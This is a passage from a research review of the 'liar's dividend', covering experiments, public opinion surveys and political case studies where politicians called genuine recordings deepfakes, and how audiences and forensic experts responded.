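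The apology had a much clearer effect on belief. Belief in the scandal was 0.33 standard deviations lower after an uncertainty denial than after an apology, and 0.25 lower after a plain denial. Trust in the media was also lower than after an apology, by 0.12 after an uncertainty denial and 0.09 after a plain denial. Denials had not lowered media trust compared with silence, so the apology probably raised it by confirming that the reporters were right.

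### The German experiment

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it was too early to conclude that denials are ineffective against video. They recruited participants in early 2024 through German-language social media and a survey platform. The 182 participants whose answers they analysed had an average age of about 30, and 63% were students.

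Each participant watched a genuine English-language clip of a speech by Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both slurred their words. The researchers asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake, using the uncertainty strategy from the American experiments, or apologised. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7 and judged the video on a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("technically manipulated").

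| | Leadership, after denial | Leadership, after apology | Manipulation, after denial | Manipulation, after apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The denial raised leadership ratings by about 1.2 points (roughly one standard deviation) and suspicion of the video by about 0.9 points (0.7 standard deviations). These effects are much larger than any in the American experiments. Even so, Comey's denial did not convince most people who read it that the video was fake, and left them on average almost exactly undecided about whether it was real.

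Viewers were also undecided about the Phelan clip after an apology, even though, as far as they knew, the politician had just admitted that it was real. Slurred speech may sound like a slowed-down recording, and the researchers defined deepfakes just before asking the question, which may also have encouraged suspicion. Mock jurors who discussed a genuine video of an airstrike in Yemen in September 2023 did not make deepfakes a central concern, according to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*.

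Grohmann and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the higher leadership rating came from suspicion of the video. The denial raised suspicion by 0.94 points, and each extra point of suspicion was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying these estimates attributes about 0.20 points of the increase to suspicion. The remaining 1.01 points of the 1.22-point total effect, or about five-sixths, were not explained by suspicion.

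The estimate of 0.20 is uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the statements but not viewers' suspicion of the video. People who already thought well of a politician may have been more willing to call the video fake, which would make the estimate too high. But the researchers measured suspicion with a single question, and a noisy measure tends to make the estimate too low. Still, the analysis gives little reason to think that most of the politicians' advantage came from viewers disbelieving the video.

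The denial had no significant effect on trust in the media, although people who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media slightly less. With 182 participants, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.42 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.12 that Schiff and colleagues found when comparing an uncertainty denial with an apology.

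### Why the results for video disagree

The apology is the most serious obstacle to comparing the two sets of experiments. A politician who apologizes confirms that the video is real and that they were drunk, so any difference between the denial and apology groups combines any benefit of denying with any harm from apologizing. Grohmann and colleagues argue that an apology used to be the customary response to damning footage, so comparing it with a denial is a fair test of which statement a guilty politician should choose. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the denial, and they acknowledge that researchers could add a group that sees no response.

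One American result complicates this explanation. An uncertainty denial raised support by 0.10 compared with an apology, but by an average of 0.17 compared with silence across the text experiments. If anything, Americans slightly preferred politicians who apologised to those who said nothing, which would make an apology the tougher comparison. The effect of an apology probably depends on the offence. Apologising for an offensive remark may repair some of the damage, since everyone can already read the words. Slurred speech might have had an innocent cause, and an apology rules that out. The German participants also rated competence and reliability, which drunkenness at work directly calls into question, whereas the Americans said whether they would support the politician.

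Familiarity may have mattered too. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants in the American studies found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and that people tend to believe what they have encountered before. Germans were unlikely to have seen either clip. But Americans who read transcripts of the same scandals did respond to denials, so familiarity could explain the American video results only if it made viewers much less responsive to denials than readers. That could happen if people remember a face or a broadcast better than a quotation.

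The German participants also had no vote and little reason to take sides. The effect of this is hard to predict. Partisans have more motive to accept a convenient denial, but American independents and even opponents responded to denials of written reports.

Little more than a year passed between the last American experiment and the German one, and image and voice generators became much better known during that time. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that publicity about deepfakes made denials more plausible. They used the uncertainty strategy, which had failed against video in both 2021 and 2022, so if they are right, it must have started working between the last American experiment and theirs. That is possible, but the studies also differ in many other ways.

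Chance is a poor explanation for the German leadership result, because even the low end of its 95% interval, which runs from about 0.9 to 1.6 points, is large. The sample is a weakness, though. It consisted mostly of young people and students, who judged slurred speech in what was probably a foreign language for most of them. The American samples also had weaknesses. In February 2021, only 44% of participants passed both attention checks, and the researchers did not record whether participants played the video. In November 2022, on another survey platform, 96% passed and 99% played it. The later null result for the uncertainty denial is therefore more convincing than the earlier result.

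### A false deepfake claim from a fact-checker

A Dutch experiment avoids the problem with apologies. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, speaking for the European Commission, about EU climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check. One version said that the makers had used AI to make Timmermans appear to say things he hadn't said, and another said only that the video contained inaccurate claims. A comparison group read neither.

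Both false fact-checks lowered the video's credibility, and people who had read one still rated it lower three days later. In a pretest with 108 people, average credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 with the one that accused the video of inaccuracy and 3.78 with the one that called it a deepfake. The size of the effect in the main experiment is uncertain, because two groups that had received identical treatment up to that point also differed significantly. Support for the climate policy did not change.

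The journal received the paper in November 2022, so a false deepfake claim could already discredit genuine video around the time the uncertainty denial was failing in the United States. Who makes the claim may explain the difference. A fact-checker, like the researchers whose warning made viewers doubt the real Romney clip, seems to have no stake in whether the video is real. If that is the reason, a politician caught on tape would do better to have an apparently independent outlet call the recording fake than to say so personally, but nobody has compared the two directly.

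Mentioning AI in the accusation again added little to its effect. The deepfake accusation reduced credibility no more than the accusation of inaccuracy, and participants found the deepfake accusation less believable. The credibility scale measures more than whether people think a video is authentic, so some participants may have accepted that Timmermans said the words but doubted that they were true.

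Hameleers and Marquart expected the false fact-checks to work best on people who thought climate change was not urgent, because they had a motive to reject the video. In their first set of results, however, the video lost more credibility among people who thought climate change was urgent. Perhaps the sceptics already doubted the video, so their belief in it had less room to fall. The result is one reason not to assume that a false denial works only on people who want to believe it.

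### When someone disproves the denial

In their April 2021 experiment, Schiff and colleagues tested whether a correction removes the benefit. One group read only about the scandal, another also read an uncertainty denial, and a third read both, followed by a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation. The statement said that the politician disputed the story but that the organisation had found evidence that the remarks were real.

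The denial alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. With the fact-check added, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than with silence, effectively no difference. Schiff and colleagues conclude that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend. The evidence for this is weak because the dividend in this experiment was small. It was less than half the size of those in the other text experiments and not significant at the usual level. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference in support between the denial with and without the fact-check was only just large enough to be significant.

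The same figures can also be read more worryingly, as showing that the politician did not clearly lose support by lying. Support was about the same as if the politician had stayed silent, with a margin of error for the difference from about −0.10 to +0.08. A politician who expects to lose no support has good reason to try a false denial, especially if many voters will never see the correction. However, the fact-check did not accuse the politician of lying, and a blunter one might have reduced support.

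The test also favoured fact-checkers. Everyone in the third group received the correction straight after the denial, the politicians were no longer active, and nobody disputed the correction. In reality, a fact-check of a leaked recording may take days and reach fewer people than the denial. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes that the researchers offered at the end.

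In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) studied the reverse case, in which the politician is innocent and the scandal video is fake. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos harmed the politician's reputation, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. This supports the idea that people listen to fact-checks about video, but clearing an innocent politician may be easier than convincing a guilty politician's supporters that a tape is real.

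None of these experiments tested what happens when a recording is proved genuine some time after a politician denies it, or when a politician makes several denials. Grohmann and colleagues say that repeated claims might eventually lose credibility and harm the person making them.

### Does the benefit grow with awareness?

Schiff and colleagues suggest in a Brookings Institution commentary, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), that denying a video may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. Their evidence is that the rallying denial failed against video in February 2021 but worked in November 2022, while the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%.

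The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and its participants were far more attentive. The uncertainty denial, which relies most directly on doubt about what is real, still had no significant effect for video.

Comparisons between individuals do not support the suggestion either. Among people from the opposing party, the rallying denial worked better on those less familiar with deepfakes, according to the supporting material. In the February 2021 experiment, denials seemed to work slightly better on people with more media literacy, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither comparison shows the effect of teaching people more about deepfakes.

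An experiment could settle this by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a lesson on voice cloning, then exposing half of each group to a false denial and testing whether it is more effective among those who had the lesson. Detecting a difference in effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 12,500 people, nearly as many as Schiff and colleagues recruited for all five experiments.

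### What follows for audio

Schiff and colleagues leave open how well denials work against audio alone. The effect may fall between those for text and video, since a recording includes a voice but no face. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, 2024) cites earlier work in which people judged political speeches less accurately from audio alone than from full video, though still better than chance. Denials should work better when the material is harder to judge. On the American figures, that would put the benefit of denying an audio recording between roughly zero and 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence.

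This is an extrapolation, and audio might fall outside that range. The politicians whose denials worked against text did not claim that anyone had used AI. Someone who denies a tape has to explain the voice on it, so they usually have to make the bolder claim that somebody faked or altered it. The video clips were also clear, subtitled excerpts of recognisable public figures, while a leaked call may be noisy and its speaker little known.

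Listeners may also reject a denial because of details in the recording. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most replies rejected a Sudanese politician's 2023 claim that an authentic leaked recording was AI-generated. Some people cited inside jokes and overlapping voices, which they thought AI could not yet produce. That argument is weaker now that voice cloning has improved.

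Many voters read what was said in a leaked recording but never listen to it. The text experiments match their situation more closely, so calling the recording a deepfake may help the politician with these voters even if it would fail with anyone who listened. Researchers could test this by presenting the same genuine call as a transcript, as audio, and as audio with a picture of the speaker, and comparing a deepfake claim with silence, a plain denial and an apology in each format. They would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups.

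## Surveys: what people say about deepfakes and trust

Surveys can show how common awareness and doubt are in a whole population, while experiments show how people react to a warning or a denial in controlled conditions. In polls from 2025 and 2026, most adults knew the term "deepfake", and about half of Americans had little confidence that they could recognise AI-made material. Americans have also become less willing to treat a photograph or video as proof. But no recent representative poll appears to have measured how many people have wrongly doubted something genuine, or how trust in audio compares with trust in other media.

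### Awareness and exposure

The most recent figures on awareness come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Veriff, which sells identity checks, commissioned the polling firm Kantar to survey 1,000 UK adults aged 18 to 64. *Britons no better than Americans at spotting deepfakes* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 74% were familiar with the term "deepfake". *Americans Struggle to Detect Deepfakes Despite High Awareness, Veriff Report Finds* (BriefGlance) gives figures from the same study of 63% for the United States and 67% for Brazil.

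The only survey on voice cloning is an older American one by Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices. In that survey, 63.6% of consumers were aware of the term "voice clone" and 54.6% were aware of "deepfake". Pindrop suggests that "voice clone" was better known because its meaning is obvious. If so, some respondents may have recognised the term without knowing how little speech a cloning system needs.

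Being familiar with a term is also a stricter standard than having heard of it. In November 2022, only 8% of participants in the American experiments on false denials had not heard of deepfakes.

Polls on exposure give lower figures. Opinium surveyed UK voters for the think tank Demos between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before local and devolved elections. In that poll, 30% recalled coming across deepfakes or other AI-made material about politicians or candidates online, whether as video, audio or pictures, and 16% said they had encountered political deepfakes more than five times (Cooke, 2026). *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports an Alan Turing Institute survey of 1,403 UK adults, in which an average of 15% said they had been exposed to harmful deepfakes such as scams and pornography. The questions are too different for the two results to show a trend.

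All such figures measure what people think they have seen, so they include genuine clips mistaken for fakes and leave out fakes that people believed.

### Confidence depends on the question

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed about 5,000 American adults on 9–15 June 2025. In Pew's report, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues write that 76% thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made "pictures, video and text", while 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could. Only 12% felt confident, according to Search Engine Journal's article on the survey, *Pew*.

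The polling company Verasight got much more confident answers in the same year. Its *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* covers a poll about text, images and video, and its *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* covers one about video alone.

| Poll of US adults | Material | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 9–15 June 2025, about 5,000 people | Pictures, video and text | 12% | 53% |
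| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 people | Text, images or video | 57% | 34% |
| Verasight, 14–20 November 2025, 1,000 people | Video | 71% | 29% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each organisation grouped the answers. Pew's 12% leaves out the roughly one third of respondents who were neither clearly confident nor clearly unconfident. Verasight's 71% includes the 26% who chose "somewhat confident", the middle of five options. Without them, it would be about 45%.

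The same thing happened with a 2025 European Union survey on social media. The Social Science Research Council reports that 61% of respondents felt confident they could recognise disinformation, whereas Yanatma (2026) reports 12%, apparently by counting only the most confident answer. A claim that "only 12%" of people trust their own judgment, or that 71% do, therefore means little unless readers know which answers people could choose from.

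### Audio is almost absent

NORC asked the same 1,071 American adults about photos, video and written content in its *Fact Forward General Adult Population Survey* in June 2024. Of these, 25% agreed that they were confident they could tell AI photos from photos taken by a human. The figure was also 25% for video, and 19% for written content. NORC did not ask about audio.

The British media regulator Ofcom did mention audio in November 2024, when 33% of UK adults said they were not confident judging whether "an image, audio or video" was AI-made. Because the question combined all three, the answers don't distinguish people who worry about cloned voices from those who worry about fake photographs. The Opinium question has the same problem. No good survey currently supports any claim that the public trusts recordings of speech more or less than video.

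### Less belief in photographs and video

The best evidence of change over time comes from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a series of polls by the Associated Press and NORC. The pollsters asked American adults how likely they were to consider information factual if it had certain characteristics, including "You have seen a photograph or video of it". They surveyed 1,043 people in September 2020, 1,019 in the summer of 2024 and 1,036 between 29 July and 10 August 2026. The table gives the results by year.

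| Characteristic of the information | Extremely or very likely to consider it factual | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in a photograph or video | 34%, 33%, 29% | 18%, 22%, 26% |
| Based in data | 66%, 62%, 60% | 8%, 10%, 10% |
| Verified by scientists | 63%, 53%, 49% | 11%, 14%, 16% |
| Verified by the media | 18%, 15%, 17% | 43%, 48%, 42% |
| Verified by federal agencies | 26%, 29%, 19% | 26%, 31%, 35% |

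The share of people who said a photograph or video would probably not convince them rose by eight points in six years. Each poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point fall in the share who said they would probably be convinced is less certain.

Deepfakes are a likely cause of some of the change, and a general loss of trust may be another. Belief in information verified by scientists fell by 14 points over the same period, which fake video is unlikely to explain. But outright doubt grew more for photographs and video than for data or scientists, and didn't grow at all for the media. Only federal agencies saw a similar rise, and trust in them flipped along party lines after 2024. So there is probably some additional doubt about visual evidence, of a few percentage points. That doubt may be reasonable, since fakes did become more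 common.

In AP-NORC polls, the share of Americans who said it was difficult to know whether information was true was about the same in 2020 (30%) and 2026 (28%). Thirty-four percent expected AI to make it harder to know whether information about the government is true, 22% expected it to make this easier, and 43% expected neither.

Malwarebytes, which sells protection against online threats, surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026) reports that the share who said they could no longer tell real from AI-generated content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. That rise is hard to reconcile with AP-NORC's flat trend, although the two surveys asked different questions. I would not rely much on the Malwarebytes figure, because it also serves as marketing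 for the company.

Concern has grown too. In the Reuters Institute's survey of news audiences in 48 markets, the average share of people worried about what is real or fake online rose by four points to 62% in 2026, according to the European Federation of Journalists' summary, *2026 Digital News Report*. Yanatma reports that the share of people in the EU who thought they had often or very often come across disinformation in the past seven days rose from 28% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. People can worry about fakes and think they see many without doubting anything real.

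### What people do when they are unsure

Two polls come closer to measuring doubt. In one, reported in ZINE's *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*, YouGov asked over a thousand Americans what they did when they couldn't tell whether online content was AI or real. 52% said they searched to verify it, 23% ignored it, 12% assumed it was fake and 2% assumed it was real. ZINE, which commissioned the poll, concludes that "default skepticism" now prevails and that people have begun to reject legitimate content as often as illegitimate content. The 12% who assumed content was fake are weak evidence for the first conclusion, and the poll provides no evidence for the second because it didn't show respondents any content.

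APN's *46% россиян перестали верить видеоконтенту в интернете* (2026) reported in September that 46% of people in Russia agreed that they no longer believe what they see online, according to a poll by the state-owned pollster VCIOM. Taken literally, the statement covers everything online, so most of those who agreed with it presumably meant that they had become more careful.

Ignoring a suspicious item may be more common than rejecting it. In Eurobarometer's June 2026 survey, *EU challenges and priorities*, 58% of 25,904 people across the EU said they had been unsure at least several times in the past week whether something online was reliable. When they suspected that information was false or misleading, 33% usually compared it with other sources and 32% ignored it. A genuine leaked recording could therefore lose much of its effect even if few people decided it was fake.

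People who do check content often examine the content itself rather than trace its source. *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a CNET survey of American social media users. In the survey, 60% looked for visual cues such as distorted hands or odd shadows, which would not help with a phone call. Another method, searching for the image or video elsewhere, was used by 25%, and 5% used a detection tool.

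### Why exposure and doubt go together

Pew surveyed 5,153 American adults on 18–24 August 2025, and 42% said they often or extremely often came across news they thought was inaccurate, according to the research firm SSRS. The Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news* reports that these people were also more likely to find it difficult to determine what was true. This correlation doesn't establish that exposure causes doubt, and the same caution applies when people who report seeing many deepfakes also distrust the news.

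The number of deepfakes people report having seen depends partly on how distrustful they are. Suppose two people each see 100 political clips in a month, two of them fake, and each person spots one of the fakes. The first also mistakes one genuine clip for a fake, and the second mistakes ten. In a survey, the first would report having seen two deepfakes and the second eleven. The more distrustful person would appear to have seen over five times as many deepfakes, although both saw two.

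A third factor could also produce the link. People who follow politics closely may encounter more fakes and more reporting about them, and may have become cynical for unrelated reasons. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that the pollsters measured. Interviewing the same people several times would show whether exposure or distrust rose first, but an event such as a scandal could still increase both. The warning experiments avoided these problems by randomly choosing who received the warning.

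ZINE's figures show that the link between exposure and confidence can change direction depending on which groups are compared. Baby boomers were more likely than Generation Z to report daily encounters with content they couldn't identify (41% against 20%) and less likely to feel confident of detecting AI (53% against 72%), which could suggest that exposure wears down confidence. But men were more likely than women to report such encounters several times a week (65% against 58%) and were also more confident (63% against 54%). ZINE suggests that each group reports what it feels comfortable admitting, which is plausible, but the poll can't confirm it.

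Knowing about deepfakes isn't consistently linked to skill at detecting them either. In the Veriff study, people familiar with deepfakes were better at detecting them in every country except the UK. Americans scored an average of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, barely above guessing. A single score like this can't show whether people who knew more about deepfakes also rejected more genuine items.

### Stated doubt and actual judgment

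Many people who say they distrust what they see online keep looking at it, so general distrust is a poor guide to what people do. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 42% of Americans got information about the government from social media at least once a day, but only 12% placed a great deal or quite a bit of trust in it. In the Russian poll, only 28% were willing to cut their use of social networks and messaging apps. People may use these sources without believing them, however.

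People also overestimate their ability to identify AI-generated content. The Nation (2026) describes a Yale Youth Poll from early March 2026 in which most members of one group were highly confident they could do this. When tested, 80% of that group could identify AI images only half of the time.

On 6–9 March 2026, Which?, the British consumer organisation, had 514 UK adults each judge three videos from a set of two real and two fake ones. The Independent's *Most people cannot spot AI deepfakes in scam test, survey finds* (2026) reports that seven in ten misjudged at least one video, including 8% who got all three wrong and 21% who got only one right. That leaves about 41% with two right and 30% with all three, an average accuracy of roughly 64%. Someone guessing would get all three right only one time in eight. Participants did better than the headline implies, and about as well as people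 do in many listening tests.

Security Magazine's *2 out of 3 Americans cannot distinguish AI voices from real voices* (2024) reports on one of the few surveys to include a voice, in which two-thirds of 1,000 Americans mistook an authentic human voice for AI. Players in Müller and Choong's 2026 listening game made that mistake about 36% of the time. The survey appears to have used only one voice, which may have sounded artificial, so its result can't be applied to real speech in general.

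Asking people directly whether they have ever doubted something real would not solve the problem. In October 2026, *Scripps News poll* (Rafferty, 2026) reported that 43% of American voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. Voters could say this only if they had discovered their mistake. People who wrongly dismiss a genuine recording are even less likely to discover theirs, because they believe they have spotted a fake.

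## Political cases in which genuine audio was called fake

Surveys measure what people say about recordings in general, but in a political scandal people have to judge a particular recording, often after the person on it has called it fake. Such a case is evidence about false denials only if the recording is genuine, and often nobody has established that. Experts support the authenticity of some recordings described here, while others are still in dispute or turned out to be fake. In the best-studied case, hardly anyone who replied to the politician accepted the denial. But failed denials are easier to document than successful ones, so the known cases can't show how often the tactic works.

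### A leaked conversation in Sudan

In 2023, soon after civil war broke out in Sudan, a recording of the politician Mubarak Ardol talking with other political figures spread on social media. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* describes a phone call in which the speakers mocked the head of the army and said they were willing to accept any offer from the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of how the public reacted, the speakers also gave contentious opinions on the 2018 revolution and on well-known politicians.

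In July, Ardol posted a joint statement on X with Nour Al-Daem Taha, who was also on the recording. They called the recording AI-generated and argued that their opponents could easily have made it, since samples of their voices were public and the technology had advanced. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even those who are deceased," they wrote. This alluded to Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the RSF leader known as Hemedti. Army supporters were claiming at the time that he was dead and that his recordings were fake.

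The study classifies Ardol's recording as authentic, citing the African Arguments article and unspecified public investigations. The article presents the case as an example of the liar's dividend but describes no test of the tape. Ardol's denial was probably false, but the published evidence for that is weaker than the case's reputation suggests.

The study examined 105 of the most-liked text replies to the statement, excluding any that contained profanity. Of these, 96 (91.4%) expressed distrust of the statement, two (1.9%) expressed trust and three (2.9%) expressed uncertainty. The other four were irrelevant or indifferent to whether the recording was real.

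The label "distrusting" covered any distrust of the recording or of what Ardol said about it. The researcher assigned each distrusting reply one to three reasons. The published percentages fit a total of 128 reasons, 45 of which were disbelief that AI had made the recording. Slightly under half of the 96 replies therefore gave this reason, although the study calls it the majority view. Another 30 reasons were calls for Ardol to take responsibility for his words, and 21 were references to his reputation, so many people rejected the denial because of who was making it.

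Some replies were carefully reasoned. One person noted that the recording had three speakers, overlapping voices and a GPS device in the background, a combination that seemed beyond AI at the time. Seven replies argued that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to fake. This is a sensible reason to think a fake less likely, since a forger needs a motive. It is also the reverse of Rini's reason for doubting an imagined tape of Donald Trump.

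The same study looked at 106 replies to a fake recording. In March 2024 a broadcaster posted audio in which Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, seemed to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. The study classed 82.1% of replies as distrusting and 9.4% as trusting, but about 24 of the 87 distrusting replies objected to the broadcaster's interpretation without disputing the recording, and some defended the orders. About a third of all replies, including the ten trusting ones, therefore raised no doubt about the recording. Only about 15 said it was AI-generated.

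Commenters in both cases seem to have judged mainly by source and politics, which happened to lead most of them to the right answer about Ardol. They might have been much kinder to a more popular politician who made the same denial. The most-liked replies also over-represent opinions that many users already share and leave out supporters who believed Ardol but stayed silent, so they aren't a representative sample of the public.

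### The rumour of Hemedti's death

The campaign Ardol alluded to had more success. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti had died and that every later sign of life was fake. Some attributed these signs to AI, others to a lookalike, a twin or a humanoid robot. Prominent politicians repeated that he was dead.

On 22 May 2023 the RSF released an audio message from Hemedti, which two forensic companies examined in *Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo Audio Clip* (2023). DeepMedia ran overlapping two-second pieces of the message through its detector, which classed the audio as authentic with 98% confidence. The company warned that it had not trained the detector on several voice-cloning systems, and that its analysis couldn't rule out a message spliced together from older recordings. Medex Forensics found stretches of complete digital silence, which suggested that someone had at least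 edited the file. The voice was probably Hemedti's, but the analysis did not show that the message was unaltered.

Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour, and *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* gives some of the results. Of 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, 52.6% believed the video was real. The other 47.4%, about 179 people, disbelieved it or were unsure. This is far more doubt than Ardol created, but the two figures are hard to compare because one comes from a survey about video and the other from replies to a post about audio. The 47.4% also includes people who were unsure, and would include anyone who suspected a lookalike rather than a deepfake.

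Wishful thinking may explain part of the difference. In the same survey, 33.1% of 557 people said they had felt happy at the news of Hemedti's death. The study suggests that some saw his death as deserved punishment and others hoped it would end the war. Few people are likely to have had a similar wish for Ardol to be innocent.

The recorded messages helped Hemedti by showing that he was alive, while his enemies benefited from calling them fake. People may also dismiss recordings as fake without any organised campaign. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) mentions a viral video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a coffee shop. Many people online dismissed it as a deepfake, despite signs that it was authentic and no evidence of manipulation.

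### Two clips from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings that he attributed to the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan. Thiagarajan belonged to the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), a rival party that governed the state. In the first clip, a speaker accuses members of the DMK of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, released on 25 April, the speaker criticises the DMK and praises the BJP.

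Rest of World reported that Thiagarajan called the first clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated". "NEVER trust an Audio clip without an attributable source," he wrote on 22 April. He cited news coverage of AI-generated songs that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, and a 2020 report about an Indian politician who used AI to make a campaign video in two languages. He also published his own analysis of the first clip, in which he presented its distortions as signs of a deepfake. After the second clip, he blamed a "blackmail gang" and again claimed the audio was fabricated, according to South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023).

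These denials relied on publicity about AI, much as Chesney and Citron had predicted. Thiagarajan only had to remind people of fakes they might have heard about, not explain how anyone had made the clips.

Rest of World sent both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a WITNESS programme that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Three teams tested the clips independently.

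| Team | First clip: 26 seconds, noisy | Second clip: 56 seconds, clearer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | First part authentic, then less like his voice, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The team in Naples collected 50 minutes of clean audio from three of Thiagarajan's speeches and measured how closely the voice on each clip matched it. The other two teams combined detection software with human judgment. Reality Defender noticed that several words were missing from the first clip, as if a voice converter had failed to pronounce them, but thought that a forger might have done this on purpose. In the second clip it found broken sentences, filler words and changes of emotion typical of real conversation.

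The agreement that the second clip is genuine is good evidence that Thiagarajan's denial of it was false. It doesn't show that he lied about the first, which could be a fake, a genuine recording of poor quality or a mixture of real and fake audio. Releasing a doubtful clip alongside a genuine one makes both easier to dismiss, because the speaker can point to faults in the doubtful clip whenever anyone mentions the genuine one.

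Scroll.in's *Palanivel Thiaga Rajan shifted out of finance ministry* reported that Thiagarajan was moved from finance to information technology in a reshuffle the following month. In August 2023, India's Supreme Court dismissed a petition for a retired judge to lead an inquiry into the clips. The judges called the petition "absolutely bogus" and said they could not inquire into political decisions about ministers' portfolios, according to Telangana Today's *SC trashes PIL seeking probe into audio clips of TN Minister* (2023). They did not rule on whether the recordings were genuine.

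It is unclear whether Thiagarajan's denial worked. He lost an important post, which suggests that it failed, but he stayed in the cabinet of a party that the voice on the tapes had accused of corruption. The denial could have helped party leaders keep him even if they did not believe it. They might also have moved him to another post without any recordings. Separating these explanations would require knowing what would have happened if he had stayed silent, a comparison that the experiments on denials could make.

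### Cases from Bolivia and Ghana

According to Wojciak and anlen, a Spanish linguist helped to authenticate a disputed recording from Bolivia, an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales planned to disrupt the elections. It is probably the call described in La Nación's *Fiscalía boliviana abre investigación contra Morales por "terrorismo"*. Morales said that the call was not genuine and accused the government of inventing cases to discredit him, but the explicit deepfake claim came from his ally, Senator Leonardo Loza, who said that their opponents were resorting to artificial intelligence "as in 2019". Prosecutors nevertheless opened an investigation for terrorism, which carries a sentence of 15 to 20 years, and other offences.

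If this was the same call, the denial did not prevent a serious consequence. But prosecutors serving under a political rival may act whether or not the public believes a tape. Supporters may also see the prosecution as proof of a plot.

A case from Ghana's 2024 election involved video, but the dispute was over what the speaker said. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) describe footage of Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's candidate for vice-president, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, and the promise caused an uproar. His campaign team quickly said the footage was doctored.

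Journalists found several videos of the speech, filmed from different angles, and the words were the same in all of them. The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign-language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, but they disagreed. Four expert teams then reviewed the footage through the WITNESS programme, and none found evidence of AI manipulation. Two of the teams used detection software, and the experts also compared the camera angles, the crowd and other visible details. The campaign did not respond further.

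Reporters with only a leaked phone call can't make most of these checks, because they have no crowd or second camera angle and often just one copy of the file. Even so, GHOne used audio to guard against later denials. It began attaching recordings of politicians' actual statements to the news graphics it shared online. This could work because a broadcaster people recognised was vouching for the audio, much as Habgood-Coote's account of trust in institutions implies. Fake "leaked" audio circulated during the same election.

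### Admitting the call or declining to confirm it

Politicians can acknowledge a leaked recording instead of calling it fake. Paetongtarn Shinawatra, then prime minister of Thailand, acknowledged and apologised for a phone call with Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader, that leaked in June 2025. The Constitutional Court suspended her in July and removed her from office in August.

Her case shows why someone might be tempted to falsely call a recording fake, but a denial might not have helped her, because Hun Sen had the full recording and published it himself. A false deepfake claim is riskier when the other person on the call is willing to confirm the conversation.

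Sheikh Hasina's party was more cautious, saying only that it could not confirm the recording that had been verified for the BBC. Such a statement encourages doubt without making a claim that forensic experts could disprove. Researchers who count only explicit claims of AI fakery will miss responses like this one.

### Recordings still in dispute

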